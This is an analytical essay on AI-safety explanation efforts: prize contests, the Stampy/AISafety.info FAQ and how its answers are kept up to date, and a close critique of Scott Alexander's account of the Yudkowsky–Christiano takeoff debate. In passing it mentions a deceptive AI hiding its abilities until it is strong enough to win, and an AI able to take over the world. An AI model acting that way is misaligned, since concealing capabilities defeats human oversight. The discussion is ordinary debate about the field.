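The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran two competitions in 2022 for people outside the field. The first, the AI Safety Arguments Competition, offered $20,000 for short arguments to persuade policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers that AI risk is real and important. An entry could be a paragraph or a line of at most 25 words. The entries posted under *AI Safety Arguments Competition* include quotations from Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom, several comparisons between humans and ants, and a paraphrase of Eminem.

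The second competition was closer to distillation. In *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials*, Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang (2022) offered up to ten $2,000 awards for explanations that someone who had never read anything about AI safety could understand. They wanted pieces that drew on several sources and were broader than the Berkeley entries, on subjects such as power-seeking or deceptive AI. Videos and podcasts were also eligible.

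| | Berkeley contest | Arguments Competition | Public explainer bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Students | Anyone | Anyone over 18 |
| Intended audience | Less expert readers than the original had | Policymakers, executives, machine-learning researchers | People new to AI safety |
| Length | Open | A paragraph or a single line | Usually under 30 minutes to read or watch |
| Money | $9,000 | $20,000 | Up to $20,000 |
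| Outcome | 17 prizes for 48 entries | About 80 winners from over 800 entries | Some awards by the end of 2022 |

The pay favored short work. About 80 winners shared the money for arguments and received an average of $250, the same as Berkeley's smallest prize for a whole article. A commenter pointed out that an excellent piece for the public bounty could take over 100 hours, so even a winner would earn less than $20 an hour. The commenter wanted larger awards because a few outstanding pieces might do most of the good. Another reader, who knew little about AI safety, offered to interview an expert and write up the result. This is close to Wentworth's adjunct distiller, but a prize for finished work doesn't help the writer and the expert find each other.

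The FTX Future Fund's regranting program originally paid for the bounty, and the center later found other funding. Woodside and colleagues said that they had awarded prizes throughout the competition and would publish the results in January. A reader later asked whether they had published them.

The Arguments Competition drew a fiercer objection from a critic on LessWrong, who called it "epistemically absolutely awful" to pay for one-liners designed to convince people, and only for those on one side. The organizers answered that they would accept only sound arguments and would check for misleading ones. LessWrong's moderators nevertheless took the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for posts that try to explain rather than persuade.

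As the critic pointed out, a good slogan can leave someone more worried about AI but no better able to say why, which matters for distillation too. One commenter suggested using multiple-choice questions to test whether readers could reproduce the reasoning of someone who worries about AI risk. That would have rewarded explanation over persuasion, and it would have worked equally well for the Berkeley entries and the public bounty. Instead, all three competitions relied on the opinions of judges, volunteers or staff. The center didn't rank its 80 or so winning arguments, because it had too little data and thought the best argument depended on the audience.

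### Before and after 2022

Prizes for explaining research existed before the Berkeley contest. The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning, which DeepMind (2017) helped to sponsor, began in the same month as the journal Distill. It had $125,000 in funding, nearly 14 times what the Berkeley contest paid out. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000, and Longterm Wiki's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* reproduces its reasons. Open Philanthropy hoped the prize would encourage a culture of understanding machine-learning systems thoroughly and help it meet researchers who could think and write clearly.

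Some later prizes in AI safety were much larger, but rewarded other kinds of work. Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft explains in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the goal was to find new considerations that might change the funder's mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The Center for AI Safety later ran SafeBench, a competition for new ways of measuring AI risks. Eight winners shared $250,000, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

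In October 2023, AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, held another contest for explanations, a three-day distillation hackathon. *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* (leillustrations and Stampy, 2023) invited people to write answers for the site and offered prizes for the best. Taking part was also the basis for applying to the project's future fellowships.

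## Courses and standing projects that produce explanations

Most contest entrants write one explanation and stop. In 2022 and 2023, other people in alignment tried for longer-lasting results by training people to write explanations or by building a reference site that its editors could keep correcting.

### The Distillation for Alignment Practicum

Callum McDougall, one of the Berkeley prize-winners, co-led a six-week course called the Distillation for Alignment Practicum with an organizer named Jonas. According to *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), work on the course began around the time of Wentworth's call that April, and Wentworth later told the organizers to rebuild it from scratch. They planned a trial run starting the week of September 16, with three to five groups of three or four participants and a facilitator for each group. Participants needed to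 have finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, or have equivalent knowledge.

Participants would spend the first week on why distillations are valuable and how to judge their impact. In the second, they would study how successful writers in the field work and analyze some foundational technical papers to see what made them compelling. The third week would cover ways to understand the source material, such as reviewing the literature and breaking a difficult concept into parts. Participants would have a rough version by the end of week four and a full post by the end of week five. In the last week, they would revise their original ideas about good distillation.

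The organizers compared this to the scientific method, with participants forming a hypothesis about what makes a distillation helpful and then testing it by writing one. They said they weren't sure of the answer themselves. But each participant would finish only one piece, near the end of the course, so the test would be weak. An applicant commenting on *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* thought the opening of the course was too theoretical, and suggested that people write something short in the first week, get feedback and refine it. This would have given everyone a second attempt, and Wentworth had warned that new distillers might need practice before they produced anything very good.

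The course also used a much broader idea of distillation than Wentworth's. Its suggested projects included explaining the connection between two research programs, and translating work on the insides of neural networks into the terms of chaos theory and back. When a reader asked how this differed from ordinary conceptual research, an organizer defined a distillation as work that "takes existing research and reinterprets it in a new light." The organizer proposed names for different kinds of distillation, such as "bushwhacking" for cutting a path through a confusing post and "propagating" for what Rob Miles does in his videos.

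The new names are useful because clarifying infra-Bayesianism and making a popular video take different skills, but the definition is less useful. *The benefits of distillation in research* also uses "distillation" too broadly, to include applying the theory of infinitely wide neural networks to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. That would be original research, and few people could do it in six weeks after an introductory course.

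The trial's output is unclear. A summary of a careers organization's profile of AI risk, posted on January 1, 2023, links to the trial's announcement and may have come out of the trial. Even if all 20 possible participants had finished, they would have written fewer than half as many pieces as the Berkeley contest received.

### Distillation in research training

SERI MATS, the training program for alignment researchers, used distillation as an exercise. One resulting post, from July 2022, distilled Evan Hubinger's *training stories*, which are accounts of how a particular training process is supposed to produce the kind of model its designers want. The exercise suits a mentorship program because a mentor can tell from a few pages whether a newcomer has understood an idea, so it can succeed even if nobody else reads the result. However, people joined the program to become researchers, so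 it had little reason to keep anyone explaining other people's work for long.

Distillation can also be part of a research project. In its retrospective on its 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS, another AI safety research program, praised Magdalena Wache for a formal account of causality between levels of abstraction. It credited Wache's "strong distillation work" with making the concepts more accessible without losing rigor, and said the work became polished in a short time. By contrast, explaining the mathematics in Wentworth's post on abstraction took two months. Perhaps Wache was better at explaining, which would support Wentworth's view that the skill is scarce, but the project also shows that one person can do both the research and the distillation.

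### Stampy and its paid writers

Rob Miles started Stampy, a question-and-answer site about the risk of human extinction from AI, later called AISafety.info. When a reader asked whether the Center for AI Safety's competitions had inspired the site's first paid fellowship, a team member said no. The team member explained that, as far as they knew, the competitions had no clear outlet for what people wrote, whereas volunteers had been building towards this platform for three years.

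Lists of frequently asked questions are usually too long to search or too short to contain the reader's question. The site tries to solve this by showing a few questions at first and bringing up related ones when a reader opens one. Readers can also search, or request an answer that nobody has written yet.

AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work in early 2023. Applicants had to start contributing to the site before the deadline, and the team chose fellows partly for the quality of their answers and partly for how well they helped other writers. This let the team see who could explain things instead of guessing from an application, but unsuccessful applicants had worked unpaid. AISafety.info ran a second fellowship at the same pay from July 3 to October 2, 2023, and selected fellows mainly through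 a three-day writing event with small cash prizes. The pay is modest, at about $14 an hour for 40 hours a week over 13 weeks, but writers can plan around it more easily than around a prize they might not win.

AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* reports receiving around $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long Term Future Fund, both for writing fellowships. Another funder had offered $75,000 for another fellowship. Steven Kaas led the fellows, who worked remotely in a group of five to ten, and Miles was to be in charge of quality control. Volunteers wrote the software in their spare time, and a larger application for money to pay developers had failed.

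A writer picks a question from a list or proposes a new one, drafts the answer in a shared document, and asks other contributors for comments on the project's chat server. A reviewer looks at the answer before it goes on the site. The project encouraged writers to work together but wanted one person in charge of each entry. Once the answer is live, any reader can click an edit button to open the document and leave a correction.

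Reviewers also need a standard for judging answers, and a broad question about AI risk has no proof to check an answer against. According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the content should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and try to represent all the major positions when they disagree. An earlier wording promised only to "mention" those positions. Neither version protects readers if most researchers are wrong, a risk the team listed among the ways the project could do harm.

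By October 2023 the site had 280 answers and hundreds more in draft, the team reported in AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. Dividing the $100,000 in grants by 280 gives about $360 per live answer, a rough figure because volunteers wrote some of the answers and the fellows also worked on drafts. Each prize-winning Berkeley explanation cost more, at $530, though many of the site's answers are much shorter than a contest entry. About 15,000 people had visited the site in the previous 30 days, before the team had done much to publicize it.

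The team used the soft launch to invite readers to find mistakes, and one soon found a mistake that reviewers had missed. This reader, who had no expertise in AI, started with the section for newcomers, which opened by describing AI systems as "increasingly capable." The reader asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of, and the team agreed that the section needed more explanation. People who already know the subject find it hard to notice a gap like this. In AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, the team later asked for criticism of two short introductions for the public and said that even a ten-word comment would help.

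Another reader found the site hard to navigate for the opposite reason, because its interface was designed for beginners. They sorted the site's several hundred questions by subject and published the list as *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, which the site then adopted.

### One answer and its revisions

AISafety.info's answer to "When do experts think human-level AI will be created?" is an example of this kind of upkeep. A version with figures from June 2024 opened with "Short answer: within your lifetime." It cited a 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059.

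In 2025 the AISafety.info team posted a revised version, *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, to the EA Forum. The revision attributed the opening claim to experts "on the whole", cited a newer survey from 2023 that gave an earlier date, 2047, and added several individual forecasts.

A reader pointed out a serious problem with the new date. The survey had two versions of its question about human-level AI. Some researchers estimated when AI would outperform people at all *tasks*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For those who were asked about all *occupations* instead, the date was 2116. The answer had included only the earlier date, which fitted its opening claim much better.

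Another commenter suggested an analysis by Tom Adamczewski that combined the two questions, and quoted a recommended description of it. A third reader found the description "completely inscrutable" because of its statistical terms. The team replied that it had edited the text to include both estimates and the combined one. The version with figures from July 2025, also published as AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, gives both dates and the combined median of 2073, and explains the difference between the dates in one sentence. The new wording omits how widely the researchers disagreed, but readers can understand it.

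| | June 2024 figures | 2025 forum post | July 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers, 50% chance | 2059 | 2047 | 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations, 2073 combined |
| Metaculus, first general AI | 2031 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Matthew Barnett's model, median | 2053 | 2033 | 2033 |

The team did not fix everything. A reader objected that an answer about what *experts* think included Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can make predictions. The team promised to make this clearer, but the July 2025 version still describes Metaculus only as combining the predictions of many individuals. That version also keeps the opening claim, which a team member had defended as true on the whole while admitting some tension with the survey. How well the claim holds depends on the definition and the reader's age. Someone who was 20 in 2025 would be 68 in 2073, but someone who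 was 50 would be 98, and hardly any adult reader could expect to see 2116.

The answer also shows how explanations go out of date. Earlier versions said that both Metaculus forecasts had been getting shorter. By July 2025, the forecast date for general AI had moved later by two years, and the team had removed that sentence. But the newest individual forecasts in this version date from 2024. One of them gave a 45% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, which was only weeks away in December 2026. A survey from 2023 is also a poor guide to what experts think three years later.

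The forum copy still gives 2047 as the survey's only date, and the objection appears only in the comments. AISafety.info posted another copy on LessWrong. Both copies direct readers to the website for the latest version, which includes the correction in its text. Similarly, the correction about the robot's goal in Khoja's winning contest entry was in a comment below it.

### Who pays for upkeep

A maintained page costs money for as long as people rely on it, whereas a contest organizer pays for an explanation only once. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal from AISafety.info, puts the team's usual spending at about $12,000 a month. Spread over 300 answers, this is $480 per answer per year, more than the grants originally paid for each one. The actual cost of upkeep is lower because the budget also covers a chatbot and videos.

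The appeal began "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut spending to $6,000 a month, was working with minimal staff, and wanted $40,000 to continue for another three or four months. The fundraiser had raised $395, enough for about two days at the reduced rate. But the site was still publishing in 2026. Alignment Research Feed, which lists new alignment writing, includes an AISafety.info article from February 26, 2026 on representation theorems, a subject closely related to the decision result that Wentworth's volunteer explained.

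The number of answers grew only slightly, from 280 in October 2023 to over 300 in 2025. The team may also have been revising old answers, which doesn't add to the total. But revision is hard to raise money for. The early grants paid for writing fellowships, and in its appeal to donors AISafety.info promised more fellowships and articles, along with videos, translations and outreach events. It did not mention keeping the existing articles accurate.

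People may put off writing the explanations that most need updating. When brook, a volunteer on the site, asked the EA Forum what was worth distilling, another contributor listed areas where the project wanted help: the plans of alignment organizations, AI policy, forecasting, and what the most powerful models could do. An explanation of any of these can be out of date within months, while an explanation of a theorem may last for decades.

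### Whether the wave of distillations helped

In a comment on *Call For Distillers* for LessWrong's annual review of older posts, a reader described a wave of distillation projects since its publication. The reader wasn't sure how much Wentworth's post had caused it, since people already seemed ready for one. Some of the results had been great, but many others felt "kinda meh," and the reader now flinched at posts with "distillation" in the title.

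The reader thought this was because good distillation takes a lot of skill and many of the writers were beginners. People naturally write up an idea while trying to understand it, and the reader had probably encouraged them to do so. But when many learners publish their attempts, good explanations become harder to find. Suppose 10 of 20 distillations are good. If beginners add another 80, of which 5 are good, readers have 15 good explanations instead of 10, but the share worth reading falls from 50% to 15%. Readers who start skipping all distillations will miss the good ones too.

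The reader argued that none of this contradicted Wentworth, because he had called for distillers rather than distillations. He had listed the skills distillers would need and recommended investing in them. Much of what followed was contests and exercises in programs like SERI MATS, which produce distillations but not necessarily people who specialize in writing them.

The distinction is a good one, though Wentworth's readers had some excuse for missing it. He advised people who wanted to be independent distillers to choose some research and start distilling it. The moderator who promoted the call on LessWrong recommended distillation as a way for newcomers to start contributing to alignment, and several guides to entering the field link to the call. The verdict is also one person's impression, not based on a count of good and bad posts, though it agrees with the researcher who had found most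 distillations, including many of their own, useful mainly to whoever wrote them.

That usefulness to the writer is a serious counterargument. The alignment researcher who had spent five months writing explanations had made this point in the same thread, soon after the call. After first deciding to learn about the field, this researcher spent a few months writing unoriginal explanations of it and found it "a great way to learn." If this is typical, a mediocre distillation can be worth writing even if nobody reads it, and judging the wave of explanations only by its value to readers leaves out much of the benefit.

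Both commenters can be right, because a beginner can learn from writing an explanation without adding to the number that readers have to sort through. The moderator had suggested that newcomers improve LessWrong's wiki pages on AI instead. AISafety.info went further, presenting writing for the site as a way into the field for aspiring researchers while holding drafts back for review. A beginner's weak first attempt could then be improved or stay in the drafts. But someone experienced has to read the drafts, and there were hundreds in 2023.

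## How an Astral Codex Ten explainer is put together, and why it was held up as a model

The organizer of the Berkeley contest recommended Scott Alexander's posts to students and credited him with having distilled "multiple complex dialogues (and even a meme)." By April 2022, Alexander had retold Yudkowsky's disputes with Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano on Astral Codex Ten. He had begun these posts before Wentworth's call, and other people recognized them as distillation. The first was out by January, about three months before *Call For Distillers*.

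Alexander's influence is clearest in the case of Callum McDougall, one of the prize-winners. McDougall first came across the MIRI conversations through Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which he called "incredibly clear and informative." He had been thinking of trying something similar with another of the conversations, and the contest prompted him to do it. He thought the conversations were hard to decipher, partly because MIRI had left them unfiltered and partly because the participants talked past each other.

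His entry takes Yudkowsky's and Christiano's positions from Alexander's account and quotes one of Alexander's analogies in full before moving on to a different log. Its tone also resembles ACX's. At one point he compares the alignment community's confusion to a film in which people have hot dogs for fingers. One reader found the entry "much more digestible than the originals."

Other praise was brief. One reader of Wentworth's call wrote only "My god is he good" about Alexander. Such praise shows that people in the field enjoyed the post and felt they understood it, but nobody tested whether its readers could explain the dispute better than people who had read the logs. Another commenter was wary of popular writing in general, because science communicators often put entertainment ahead of accuracy and mislead people. The commenter did not mention Alexander, but the worry is fair to raise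 about a blog with a large general readership. The originals are public, so anyone can compare them with his version.

### How the post sets up the dispute

The post opens in 2008, when Alexander was one of thousands of blog readers watching the economist Robin Hanson argue with Yudkowsky about the future of AI. Hanson expected the change to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, which looked less likely by 2022, so Alexander presents Christiano as the new champion of gradual change. He adds that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, which Alexander hadn't realized until they talked.

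The explainer quotes Christiano's thesis, a measurable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. On this view, people will live through several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme change arrives.

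In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky's thesis is that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once someone knows what to graph, and still be sudden by the measures people care about. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A third-tier journal reports some improvement on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

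Alexander then sorts Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano into two "contingent" and two "fundamental" ones. The contingent ones are that regulators will keep useful AI off the market, so that it hardly affects economic output, and that a deceptive AI may hide its abilities until it is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky made these points in several places with different examples, including self-driving cars, vaccines and house-building, so the sorting saves readers a lot of work. Alexander never labels the two fundamental objections, but they seem to be that general intelligence arrives suddenly, as it did between chimps and humans, and that AI can improve itself.

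Alexander's setup wrongly describes a slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve." On an exponential curve the doubling time never changes, so an economy that doubles every 25 years will never double in four. Christiano expects the doubling time to shrink. In conversation with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI making AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into 12 months, which few readers would call slow. Alexander came to think "slow takeoff" was a misleading name, and in a 2023 post he called his earlier use of it a mistake.

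### One conversation made from several texts

Alexander warns readers that the real story is "scattered over several blog posts and chat logs" and that he will tell it as if it all happened at once. His main sources are *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano published in February 2018, and the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). In the first part of the transcript, Yudkowsky comments on the essay passage by passage over an afternoon and evening in September 2021, and in the second part he and Christiano talk. Alexander also uses *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky, and readers' comments.

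His treatment of self-improvement reads like a conversation, but its turns come from four different years.

| Turn in the post | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky asks why growth would stay slow once minds run much faster | *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* | 2013 |
| "Paul answers" | *Takeoff Speeds* | February 2018 |
| Yudkowsky objects | Comments on the essay | September 2021 |
| Christiano's next reply | Alexander's guess | April 2022 |

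The opening turn is about Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky asks whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still take a year and a half to produce the next doubling. Alexander gives the naive answer as 0.000015 years, which is ten times too long and should be about 47 seconds.

Alexander merges Christiano's essay with Yudkowsky's commentary, which makes the argument much easier to follow. The commentary goes through the essay in order, under 13 headings, and often repeats itself. Alexander builds most of the middle of his post from the material under two of those headings, and puts each argument next to an answer.

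However, the merged version makes Christiano appear to be responding to Yudkowsky, when he had written his side years earlier. Readers may wonder why he ignores some of Yudkowsky's objections, which he hadn't yet heard. The merged version also makes the live conversation look like a separate, later event. Alexander writes that the two had been taking potshots from a distance until someone got them into the same chat room. But in the transcript, the conversation starts 44 minutes after the last time stamp on Yudkowsky's commentary.

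Alexander found that conversation disappointing because both men were "on their best behavior, by which I mean boring." But it was testier than he suggests. Yudkowsky kept calling Christiano's forecast "the Prophecy," and about fifteen minutes in, Christiano told Yudkowsky he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was failing to understand him, not trying to, or just being annoying for effect.

### Chimps, humans and the sales department

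Chimp and human brains are built in much the same way, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that a small change in a mind's design can enormously change what it can do. Christiano replies that chimps were not being selected for skill with technology. When abilities like tool use began to matter for survival, they could improve quickly because there had been so little selection for them before. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should not leave such large, easy gains untouched.

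Alexander adds a calculation that supports Yudkowsky's position. The step from chimps to humans took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. If going from chimp-level to human-level AI took the same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, it would take about a year, though Alexander calls the comparison forced.

He also adds the analogy that McDougall quoted, which supports Christiano's side. A company keeps improving its products but, through some oversight, has no sales department. When the chief executive starts one, sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions of units. This apparent leap in ability can happen only at a company whose chief executive has been strangely uninterested in profit.

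The analogy conveys Christiano's idea faster than his own paragraph about narrow metrics does. But it also assumes that developers already know what is missing, which the two sides dispute. Every chief executive knows what a sales department is, so leaving one out is a blunder. Yudkowsky thinks the missing ingredient of general intelligence may be something nobody has discovered, and a company can't identify it just by wanting profit. Competition makes developers look harder for large gains, but it can't ensure that they find them early or one small piece at a time.

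The retelling also changes the order of the argument. In the transcript, Yudkowsky first quotes Christiano's one-line summary, that chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful, and answers that they're nearly useless because they're not *general*. Christiano then concludes that we can learn little about AI from evolution, and Yudkowsky replies. Alexander leaves out the summary, so readers can't see that Yudkowsky is reusing Christiano's wording to disagree with him. Alexander also moves Christiano's conclusion ahead of Yudkowsky's first answer and drops Yudkowsky's reply to it.

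In that reply, Yudkowsky explains why he treats humans as more than an analogy. Evolution works by adding a modest number of genes to an animal already good at being a chimp. If that produced so many new abilities at once, a small addition to a chimp-like mind can yield one that generalizes far more widely. Yudkowsky argues that this is a fact about which minds are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, so AI developers could come across such a design too.

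Alexander left out this passage, in which Yudkowsky explains why he keeps bringing up chimps, and the omission makes Yudkowsky look inconsistent. Alexander says that Yudkowsky "sort of kind of grants" Christiano's point and then falls back on his 2013 paper, in which he recommends reasoning about how AI will work instead of trading analogies. Alexander complains that someone with that policy should stop bringing up chimps.

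The omission matters because Alexander tells readers that Christiano convinced him not to give the chimp example too much weight, and they can't judge whether Alexander was right to be convinced without seeing Yudkowsky's best answer. That answer doesn't settle the dispute. Christiano can accept that such designs exist and still expect developers to build many useful, weaker systems first, and Yudkowsky allowed that a different technology might take a smoother path.

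### Self-improvement and the threshold

Christiano argues in his essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops don't work so smoothly, and compares a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 with one of 1.001. This time Alexander quotes the whole reply. He also quotes several paragraphs of Christiano's essay, where Yudkowsky had quoted one sentence in the transcript. But he admits that the comparison confused him. He could see no equivalent of neutron decay, so he thought any AI that can consistently improve its intelligence would count as "critical."

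The multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission in a nuclear reaction causes. At 0.999, one fission leads to an average of 1,000 fissions, including itself, before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction keeps growing and is about 22,000 times its original size after 10,000 generations. For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If discoveries get harder fast enough, each gain leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out, even though the AI can always improve itself a little more.

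Alexander had material for this explanation in the Christiano passage he had just quoted, which describes systems that "fizzle out" after a few improvements. He then invents an example in which Elon Musk becomes immortal, replaces his brain with a computer he can edit, and works on making himself smarter. The first breakthrough takes a year. The second might take longer, because he has already made the easiest discovery, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter.

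If each breakthrough takes 90% as long as the one before, Musk can make any number of them within ten years, but he will have made only seven by then if each takes 110% as long. Yudkowsky meant his comparison to convey that a modest difference in this ratio determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Alexander had nearly reconstructed that comparison, but he concluded that his own account made more sense than talking about criticality.

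McDougall doesn't mention the threshold in his summary of the dispute. A reader of his entry objected that Yudkowsky wasn't predicting an explosion as soon as AI gave researchers any help, only once it gave enough. As an example of too little help, the reader had a 10% gain take intelligence from 10 to 11, then to 11.1 and 11.11. Someone else pointed out that gains of 10% would compound, to 12.1 and then 13.31, and the first reader conceded. The original numbers were a good example of fizzling out, but only because each gain was a tenth of the last, which isn't 10% growth.

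Alexander's admissions of confusion are among the best things in the post. When he takes up a long comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, he again says he isn't sure he fully understands it but will try. Readers then know which parts to trust less, and anyone who knows better can correct him. A student writing for judges has a strong incentive to hide such doubts.

### Guessing the next reply

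At one point Alexander asks, "What would Paul respond here?" and answers on Christiano's behalf. In this answer, AI research uses both human and AI labor, and each breakthrough takes less human work as AI improves. The human work per breakthrough will fall to 0.001 hours before it falls to zero, so removing the last human makes little difference.

This is a good guess, because Christiano had said something very similar in the live conversation, which Alexander could have quoted. Christiano talked about AI making people and AI together twice as good at AI research, and expected AI to overtake humans when it was roughly as fast as they were.

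He then gives Yudkowsky two possible replies and rejects both. In the first, no AI can do two-thirds of the work in groundbreaking research unless it can do all of it. Alexander doubts this, because interns probably do much of the work in some laboratories and still need the professor for the hardest problems. In the second, AI passes through the intermediate levels in hours or days. This one is close to Yudkowsky's actual view. In the commentary, he says that people took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their minds to barely building AI, and compares this to a month, or possibly an hour, of AI progress. (On the scale Alexander used for chimps, it would be about 12 hours.)

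When Christiano made the argument in person, however, Yudkowsky mostly attacked how Christiano measured progress. He asked whether a field could count as moving twice as fast if journal editors still took as long as ever, and what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Neither of Alexander's imagined replies includes this objection. It helps explain why the two men had so much trouble finding a prediction to disagree about, a difficulty Alexander reports with little explanation.

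Guessing also led Alexander to attribute an example to the wrong person. He understands Christiano as saying that the loop of self-improvement had already started with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In the transcript, Christiano says that Codex is "still not useful," and Yudkowsky mentions that some people thought it was. Alexander is right about the general idea, because Christiano did expect bad coding assistants and then slightly better ones. He also labels most of his guesses as guesses, so a careful reader won't mistake them for quotations.

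The post closes with a verdict, which favors Christiano overall but says that opinion had moved towards Yudkowsky.

### Measured against Wentworth's list

Wentworth wanted an independent distiller to explain the motivation for a piece of work, invent new examples, find the key intuitive story and connect it to the applications. Alexander explains the motivation very well. If takeoff is gradual, he says, people will see it coming and can test weaker AIs and involve governments, but nobody will control the whole process. If it is sudden, the safety work must be ready in advance, and whoever builds the first such AI will decide how to use it. The slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on influencing governments and companies instead of getting every technical detail right beforehand.

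This also connects the dispute to a practical choice, as Wentworth asked. The ending weakens the connection, though, because Alexander advises preparing for both scenarios and worrying about which is more likely only where there are real tradeoffs. A reader choosing between technical research and policy faces such a tradeoff and gets little help with it.

The post has plenty of new examples. One of the best concerns *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Alexander supposes that an AI starts at a perplexity of 100 and improves by one point a year. It is useless at 80 but can take over the world at 79. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the change was gradual.

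Alexander's key intuitive story is a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. He thinks anyone who predicts a huge cliff just out of sight needs more evidence than someone who predicts more of the same. The image is easy to remember, but it represents Christiano's side. Yudkowsky's main complaint about the essay was that it treated smooth progress as the default and put the burden of proof on everyone else, and the plateau image does the same.

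In other ways the post differs from the work Wentworth described. Alexander was writing for people outside the field, and he keeps their attention with jokes. To show that people can reach any conclusion by choosing the right analogy, he has one side argue that AI will be slow because a computer has a hard case, like a turtle, and the other that it will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. The joke accurately illustrates the problem with arguing by analogy. The post's faults come from what Alexander cut, rearranged or misunderstood, so the commenter who worried about entertainment would have found little to object to in the jokes.

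Alexander also judges the arguments he explains, which Wentworth's distiller would rarely need to do with a proven theorem. Readers of an argument about chimps reasonably want to know whether the explainer finds it convincing. But an explainer who takes sides can easily give one side stronger arguments. Alexander imagines one answer from Christiano, which he doesn't rebut, and two from Yudkowsky, both of which he does.

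This makes the post a difficult model for students. Its long quotations, everyday analogies and admissions of confusion are easier to copy than Alexander's background. He had followed the argument since 2008, knew the older papers and had discussed Christiano's views with him. McDougall spent a year trying to understand the arguments about AI safety before writing his entry, and he thanked five people by name for their feedback.

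## Does telling a dispute as a contest between people flatten it?

Alexander's titles for his posts on the MIRI conversations present them as contests between two people: *Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents*, *Yudkowsky Contra Cotra On Biological Anchors* and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A student who uses these posts as models may well copy the format, so it matters whether it leaves readers with an oversimplified view of the dispute.

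Telling a dispute as a contest between people could flatten it in several ways. Readers may accept or reject an argument based on what they think of the person making it. They may think there are two views when there are five. They may also learn who won without learning the *crux*, a belief that would change one side's conclusion if that side changed its mind about it. Readers who can't identify a crux haven't understood the dispute. One example is whether competing companies routinely miss enormous gains. If Christiano came to believe that they do, he would lose much of his reason for expecting a gradual takeoff.

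Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has complained about ACX by name, but his complaints are about posts on his own opinions. Other people have criticized how alignment researchers argue with each other, without blaming Alexander for it. Neither criticism shows that the takeoff post flattens the dispute it covers, so this section starts with the post itself.

### Keeping score

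Alexander enjoys the contest. He compares Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson to Lincoln–Douglas and the Scopes Trial, and calls the later exchange of analogies "The Wimbledon Of Reference Class Tennis." Under his last heading, "And The Winner Is…", he answers "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally."

That verdict is about opinion, not arguments. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 69% chance to Christiano's prediction about world output. The figure had fallen by about 4% since the debate, which Alexander took as a sign that Yudkowsky had won some people over. But Alexander had reported near the top of the post that Christiano himself saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, which leaves about 67% for a slow one. The forecasters had started at 72% or 73% and ended up within a couple of points of Christiano's own estimate. Anyone keeping score sees a small loss for Christiano, while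 anyone comparing the numbers sees people moving closer to what he believed. (The two figures may not define a fast takeoff in quite the same way.)

Alexander also cites a survey by Rafael Harth, who asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1, "strongly Paul," to 9, "strongly Eliezer." The median moved from 5 to 7. A scale like this can't represent someone who shares Yudkowsky's conclusion but not his reasons, and at least one such person had explained their view at length under one of the published logs.

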